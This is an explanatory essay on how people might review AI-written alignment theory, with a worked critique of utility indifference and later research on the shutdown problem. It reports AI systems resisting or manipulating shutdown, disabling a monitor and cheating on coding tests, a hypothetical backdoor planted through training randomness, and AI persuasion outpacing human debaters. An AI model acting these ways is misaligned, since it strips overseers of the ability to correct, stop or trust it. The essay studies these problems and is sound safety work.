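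Training may make errors in AI-written theory slightly or much harder to see. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that because developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, the errors that remain will mostly be ones people miss.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 flawed papers have obvious flaws and 20 have subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 papers and miss 26. If training eliminates the obvious flaws, only the 20 subtly flawed papers are left, and reviewers miss 18. This is an improvement, although they now catch only one flawed paper in ten. If training instead teaches the system to turn obvious flaws into subtle ones, reviewers miss 90. In both cases reviewers would find far fewer flaws than before and might wrongly conclude that the system had become reliable.

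AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. The same paper describes a hypothetical agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The file name could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Copies of one AI system are likely to make the same mistakes, so approvals from several copies don't count as separate checks. The same is true of approvals from referees who learned a proof from the same person. Ten papers written by these copies might each give good evidence that a system is safe, but if all ten assume the same account of how AI systems behave, an error in that account could make them all wrong.

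Scientists often correct a shared mistake by testing its consequences. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Geometers also had decades to find out which of the Italian school's theorems were false. But a developer who relies on a wrong theory of safety may discover the mistake only from the behaviour of a system already in use.

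Mathematicians also rarely need to consider sabotage. Mochizuki's critics accuse him of refusing to admit a mistake, not of planting one. Leike gives the hypothetical example of a malicious AI author that could plant a backdoor (a hidden way of triggering unwanted behaviour) in another model by secretly controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible could read the training code carefully and still approve it.

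### Questioning an AI author

In other ways an AI author would be easier to deal with than a human one. Scholze and Stix had a week with Mochizuki, and Perelman gave a few lectures and then stopped responding to questions. An AI system can answer questions from any number of readers for as long as they like. It can also restate an argument in terms they already know, as Kirti Joshi tried to do for IUT nine years after the papers appeared.

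A reader can ask several copies of the system the same question without showing them one another's answers. If the copies justify a step in incompatible ways, at least one justification is wrong. The reader learns less if they agree, because the copies had the same training.

Developers can also test an AI author on problems whose answers they already know. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using research that people completed after the system's training cutoff. It also proposes an exercise in which one team gets an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

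Planting errors for reviewers to find would measure how often they miss one, which mathematicians have seldom been able to do for their own refereeing. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1% of planted errors, the reviewers would have to find about 300 in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to errors like the planted ones, and an AI system may make mistakes of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

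Researchers can also test parts of a theory on existing models. Carlsmith points out that as AI has improved, some ideas about deception and oversight that were once purely theoretical have become testable. If a theory implies that one training method makes models more honest than another, researchers can train small models both ways and compare them, much as Chen and colleagues did. A failed prediction would be strong evidence against that part of the theory, but a successful one would be weaker evidence for it, because the theory is meant to cover systems far more capable than those tested.

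Long conversations with an AI author carry a different risk, that the reader is persuaded without having checked anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again.

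The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

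These participants were members of the public discussing politics or charity, so we can't infer from the figures how easily an AI system could mislead a logician about a definition. The experiments also measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they became more accurate. But the results are a reason to distrust the feeling of being convinced, which is useful evidence only if right theories produce it much more often than wrong ones. Suppose a reader starts out 50% sure of a theory, and its AI author can convince them of 95% of right theories and 90% of wrong ones. Being convinced should then raise their confidence only to 51%.

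The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' study averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the systems to about the debaters' message length and writing speed, the systems lost their advantage and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that much of their persuasiveness came from supplying so much information so quickly. People reviewing a theory could impose a similar limit by asking about one step at a time and checking each short answer before going on. Tao questioned Edward Nelson about a single step in this way, and they settled the matter in four days.

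### How sure a developer needs to be

A review usually ends in a degree of confidence, and a developer then has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Suppose that relying on a theory brings a gain G if the theory is right and a loss L if it is wrong, compared with leaving things as they are. If p is the probability that the theory is right, the expected result of relying on it is

pG − (1 − p)L.

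This is positive when p(L + G) is greater than L, so the developer should act only if

p > L/(L + G).

If the possible loss equals the possible gain G, acting on the theory is worthwhile when it is more likely right than wrong. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the probability p that the theory is right must exceed 0.99. A developer who acted at p = 0.98 would have an expected loss of G, since 0.98G − 0.02 · 99G = −G.

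The Kepler referees were 99% certain of Hales's proof, and James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain of the Riemann proof while others were still checking it. That is enough for a mathematician to start working out the consequences, because a mistake would only waste some effort. But a developer with 99 times as much to lose as to gain should keep checking. The developer also has to be sure of the definitions and the assumptions. Even if Lean has completely verified the proof, the developer needs to be about 99.5% sure of each to reach 99% overall.

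Mathematicians can usually afford to wait for more certainty, and in the meantime they can publish conditional results. A developer may have a deadline, for instance because a less careful competitor is about to release a similar system. If waiting has an expected cost W, acting is better than waiting when pG − (1 − p)L is greater than −W. The threshold then falls to

p > (L − W)/(L + G).

With L = 99G and W = 9G, this is 0.90 instead of 0.99. Real urgency can therefore justify acting on a theory that a mathematician would still call unproved. But a developer who wants to release a product also has a motive to exaggerate the harm from waiting, so reviewers should examine the developer's estimate of that harm as critically as the theory.

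The threshold also depends on how people use the theory. Researchers who use it only to choose their next experiment lose little if it is wrong. If their possible loss is a tenth of the possible gain, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. They could reasonably start working with an AI-written theory that they think is probably wrong, long before anyone could justify using it to decide whether a system is safe to release.

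## Reviewing a piece of alignment theory step by step

Somebody has to review a theory before a developer can compare it with such a threshold. Utility indifference, a proposal for making an agent neutral about whether its operators press its shutdown button, is a good theory to practise on. Its theorem is correct but does not deliver what people wanted. Reviewers of AI-written theory should fear that fault most, so the proposal can stand in for such work even though humans wrote it.

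In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to both. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), including Armstrong, examined a version of this idea and found its faults themselves. Because those faults are already known, this example is easier than a real review, where nobody knows the answer.

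### The proposal in numbers

In the model, an agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. The programmers supply two utility functions, which are rules that score every outcome. The normal one describes the agent's ordinary work and may contain mistakes, and the other rewards shutting down.

Soares and colleagues want to combine the two so that the agent pursues its normal goal unless someone presses the button, in which case it shuts down. The agent should have no reason to prevent or cause a press, and any new agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands.

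Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 if it carries on and 1 if it shuts down. If it thinks the programmers are 50% likely to press the shutdown button, its expected score is 5.5. Lowering that chance to 10% would raise its expected score to 9.1, so it has a reason to hide the button or mislead the programmers. If the score for shutdown were raised to 20, the agent would instead have a reason to get the button pressed, and might do harm on purpose to make that happen.

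Utility indifference adds a correction of 9 to the shutdown score, so the agent expects 10 either way. For each first action the agent considers, the correction is

expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does.

Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making the machines obey the button would lower its score by 0.1. If it makes them obey, it expects 9.9 for carrying on and 1 for shutting down. The correction adds 8.9 to the shutdown score, so the agent expects 9.9 either way. If it doesn't make them obey, it expects 10 for carrying on. The shutdown function may give machines that ignore the button a score of −1,000, but the correction then rises to 1,010, which brings the total back to 10. The agent therefore won't give up 0.1, or any other amount, to keep the button working. It is indifferent to a press, as promised, but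 it violates the requirement about the new agents it builds.

### Checking the statement and asking for two pages

A review should begin by comparing the statement with what people wanted. Arbital's reference page *Utility indifference* describes the goal as an AI that wants to preserve its button and wants neither to prevent nor to cause a press. Indifference addresses only the wish to prevent or cause a press, so even before reading any proof, a reviewer can suspect that an indifferent agent might let the button break. The 2015 paper also begins with a broader idea of corrigibility, which includes not deceiving the programmers and repairing broken safety measures, but its requirements for the button include neither.

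A statement fails this check when a word means less in the theorem than in the introduction. In 400 pages of new definitions, such a word might depend on dozens of others. The reviewer should ask the author to expand the main theorem until it contains only familiar terms and to give, for each definition, one example that satisfies it and one that doesn't. If no example satisfies the definition of a safe agent, the proof isn't worth reading.

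Next, the reviewer asks for the argument in two pages. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a retelling by another writer, shows this is possible, using a casino game as an analogy. You divide $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one you get. A casino attendant promises to top up the blue box to match the red one, so you put all your money in the red box. In the same way, the agent puts all its effort into the case where nobody presses the button. For example, an AI that coordinates a fleet of drones would do nothing to make sure they could land safely if someone pressed it.

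A bad summary lists the theory's parts without explaining why the conclusion follows from them. For a long text, the two-page summary should also show where the author proves each claim.

### Finding the decisive step and trying to break it

The decisive step in utility indifference fits on one line. Let p be the chance of a press, N the expected normal score if nobody presses, and S the expected shutdown score if somebody does. The agent's expected score for an action is

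(1 − p) · N + p · (S + N − S) = N.

Both p and S disappear. Without p, the agent gains nothing by changing only the chance of a press. Without S, it also ignores everything the shutdown function was supposed to make it care about. Soares and colleagues doubt that the neglect of the machines is easy to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

If nobody can name such a step, or the author names a different one each time, the review should pause until someone can. A reader of a 400-page theory would have to work backwards from the conclusion to find it, as Mochizuki's critics did, and that might take longer than the rest of the review.

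Next, the reviewer tests whether the argument proves too much. The calculation works for any S, so the reviewer can swap the shutdown function for one that rewards the agent for speeding up when someone presses the button. This agent is just as indifferent to whether the button is pressed. An argument that infers safety from indifference alone would imply that this agent is safe too, so that argument is wrong. The theorem still holds because it is only about indifference.

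A long theory needs to be tested against a set of bad agents, such as one that lies and one that builds disobedient copies. For each agent, the author has to point to the line in the theory that excludes it. A theory that excludes none of them has failed.

The reviewer should then try a small case. Soares and colleagues use a coin toss that gives the agent a normal score of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, N is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so N would be 10 and the agent builds the arm.

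This breaks the requirement not to cause a press, although the theorem is still correct. The arm changes both how likely a press is and which outcomes go with a press. Even if the coin landed heads only once in a million tosses, the agent would still count the gamble as a sure 10, while arranging for its own shutdown in the other 999,999 cases.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) argues that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a program is safe, but no finite list of passed tests can prove it. For a 400-page theory, the author should supply the smallest system that meets all the definitions, with every quantity worked out. If even that system is too complicated to calculate by hand, the reviewer loses one of the easiest ways to find a mistake.

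### Rebuilding and formalizing the argument

Next, people or models that do not share the author's training should try both to derive the conclusion and to refute it, starting from the definitions and requirements without seeing the proof.

Reviewers need to compare more than the conclusions of two versions, as the casino guide's account of the coin problem shows. The blue box contains $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. You get the red box if someone presses a button, so the attendant puts $50 in it to match the blue box's average value. If you see that the coin landed tails, you press the button and take the $50. A plan to press only on tails is therefore worth $75 on average. Under the 2015 formula, the same plan with the same prizes would be worth $100, because the correction depends on the plan.

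The casino gambler and the 2015 agent interfere with the button for different reasons. Recalculating the amount in the red box after the coin is visible would stop the gambler but not the agent, which builds its arm before the toss. Someone who fixed the casino version might wrongly think they had fixed the original.

A rebuild fails if people produce a different theorem or keep getting stuck in the same place, as Project LANA did. With 400 pages to rebuild, several groups could each take a different part while another group works from only the statement of the decisive step. The review would then take months, and the rebuilders would need a way to ask the author questions.

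The 2015 paper should be fairly easy to formalize because its model uses finite sets and averages. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) has already used Lean to prove the theorem behind the 2015 paper's framework. According to that theorem, anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing an expected score.

Writing the proposal in Lean would also expose a small omission. The paper neither excludes actions that make a press certain nor explains how to score them. N is undefined for such actions because it is an average over the cases in which nobody presses. Lean treats division by zero as zero, so a careless formal version could give certain shutdown a score of 0, and an agent that expected a negative score for every other action would then prefer shutdown.

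A formalization fails if the code proves a different statement from the one in the text. For a long theory, the author should therefore approve the formal definitions and the decisive step before anyone works on the proofs.

### Recording assumptions and assigning a status

Even a perfect formal proof would depend on assumptions about real systems. The agent has to maximize expected utility, and training has to give it the utility function the designers wrote. The programmers also have to be able to define safe shutdown, an assumption Soares and colleagues admit is unrealistic. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its machines at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building apart might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

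*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) examines a similar assumption when it considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down as a failsafe. An AI whose goal is to press its shutdown button might find a way to press it without shutting down, and one whose goal is to shut down might choose a disastrous method, such as blowing up the world.

Reviewers should record who could test each assumption and how. If an assumption is false for the intended system, the theory can't be applied to that system. For a 400-page text, someone also has to write down what every definition corresponds to in a real machine.

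The last step is to assign a status to each claim, since one paper can contain both good and bad claims. A claim is *rejected* if reviewers find a counterexample or an error that can't be fixed, and *open* if nobody has settled it. It is *conditional* if it follows from an assumption that nobody has established. It is *accepted for a named use* if reviewers are confident enough in it for that use, though they may need more confidence for another.

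| Claim about utility indifference | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent with the corrected score gains nothing by changing only the chance of a press | Accepted for use as a lemma about ideal agents |
| An agent that sees a press will shut down safely | Conditional on a correct definition of safe shutdown |
| Judging actions by what they cause, instead of assuming that nobody presses, would solve the coin problem | Open in the 2015 paper |
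| Utility indifference makes an agent corrigible | Rejected |

This step fails if people later cite the accepted lemma as evidence that a real system is safe. A long theory also needs a map of which claims depend on which, so that a reviewer who rejects a definition can find every theorem that uses it.

### Work on the shutdown problem since 2015

Armstrong's own version of utility indifference avoids the neglect of the machines, according to Soares and colleagues, but its agents act as if they had false beliefs and accept bad gambles. Later researchers have mostly tried other ways of combining the two goals or changed the requirements.

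In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) first lets the agent refuse any change to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. The reward for each action is then the score it would be expected to achieve if the agent refused, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts. The agent counts only this immediate reward. Suppose its normal work is worth 10, disabling the shutdown button first lowers that by 0.1, and the bonus is 0.01. Working normally earns 10.01 if the agent accepts shutdown and 10 if it refuses, while disabling the button earns at most 9.91. The agent therefore leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown.

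Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When their goal was simply to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time. They still cheated in about 90% of cases, so the transformed goal reduced their resistance to shutdown but did not stop them from cheating.

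But the basic version of this agent would not give up 0.1 for upkeep either, since it gets 9.91 if it maintains the button and 10.01 if it neglects it. An extension penalizes creating agents that resist correction, which would cover the construction machines. It assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, and letting the button decay would not be on that list. Hudson acknowledges that an AI might prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect.

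Another approach is to rank the goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent separate scores for waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing its task. It weights them so that success at the task can't make up for a safety failure, which means this agent would give up the 0.1. New agents obey shutdown commands because the model requires them to inherit the same scores.

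Nayebi's theorem for agents that act over many steps shows why reviewers should put numbers into assumptions. Let γ be the value of a reward relative to the same reward one step earlier. The theorem assumes that every safety margin is larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times a bound on the reward in one step. The theorem's weights run from largest to smallest, so the bound is more than four times the fourth weight, while one of the margins is smaller than that weight. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ is less than 1/9. An agent that discounts future rewards this heavily hardly plans ahead, so the theorem doesn't cover the agents people worry about, which do plan ahead.

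*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for a kind of ranking, using utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Soares and colleagues had already noted that an agent that put keeping the button working above all else might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They left open how much the agent should be willing to give up to keep the button working.

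*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) drops the requirement that the agent must not want to cause its shutdown button to be pressed. It proposes giving the AI the goal of being shut down, so that it turns itself off if it escapes human control. The 2015 objection was that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

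Elliott Thornley proposes agents with no preference between histories of different lengths, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this sacrifices too much performance. Researchers trained such agents to collect coins in a simple grid, where pressing a button gives them more time. The ideal agent presses the button half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. If the short game offers one coin and the long one 100, it averages 50.5 coins.

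Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown problem is as hard as the theorems suggest. An agent that cares about human preferences would take an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Soares and colleagues had considered an agent that learns from people like this. If its goal is people's inner satisfaction, it may listen to them to learn which drugs satisfy them most, but still resist when they try to stop it from drugging them. Thorstad's answer works only if the agent has learned to care about the right thing, and the shutdown button is meant for cases where it hasn't.

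Researchers also test shutdown behaviour in existing models. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recordings of ordinary tasks into tests by adding shutdown requests at different points. A similar test could give a model a task in which keeping a stop command working takes a little extra effort, and measure how often the model keeps it working.
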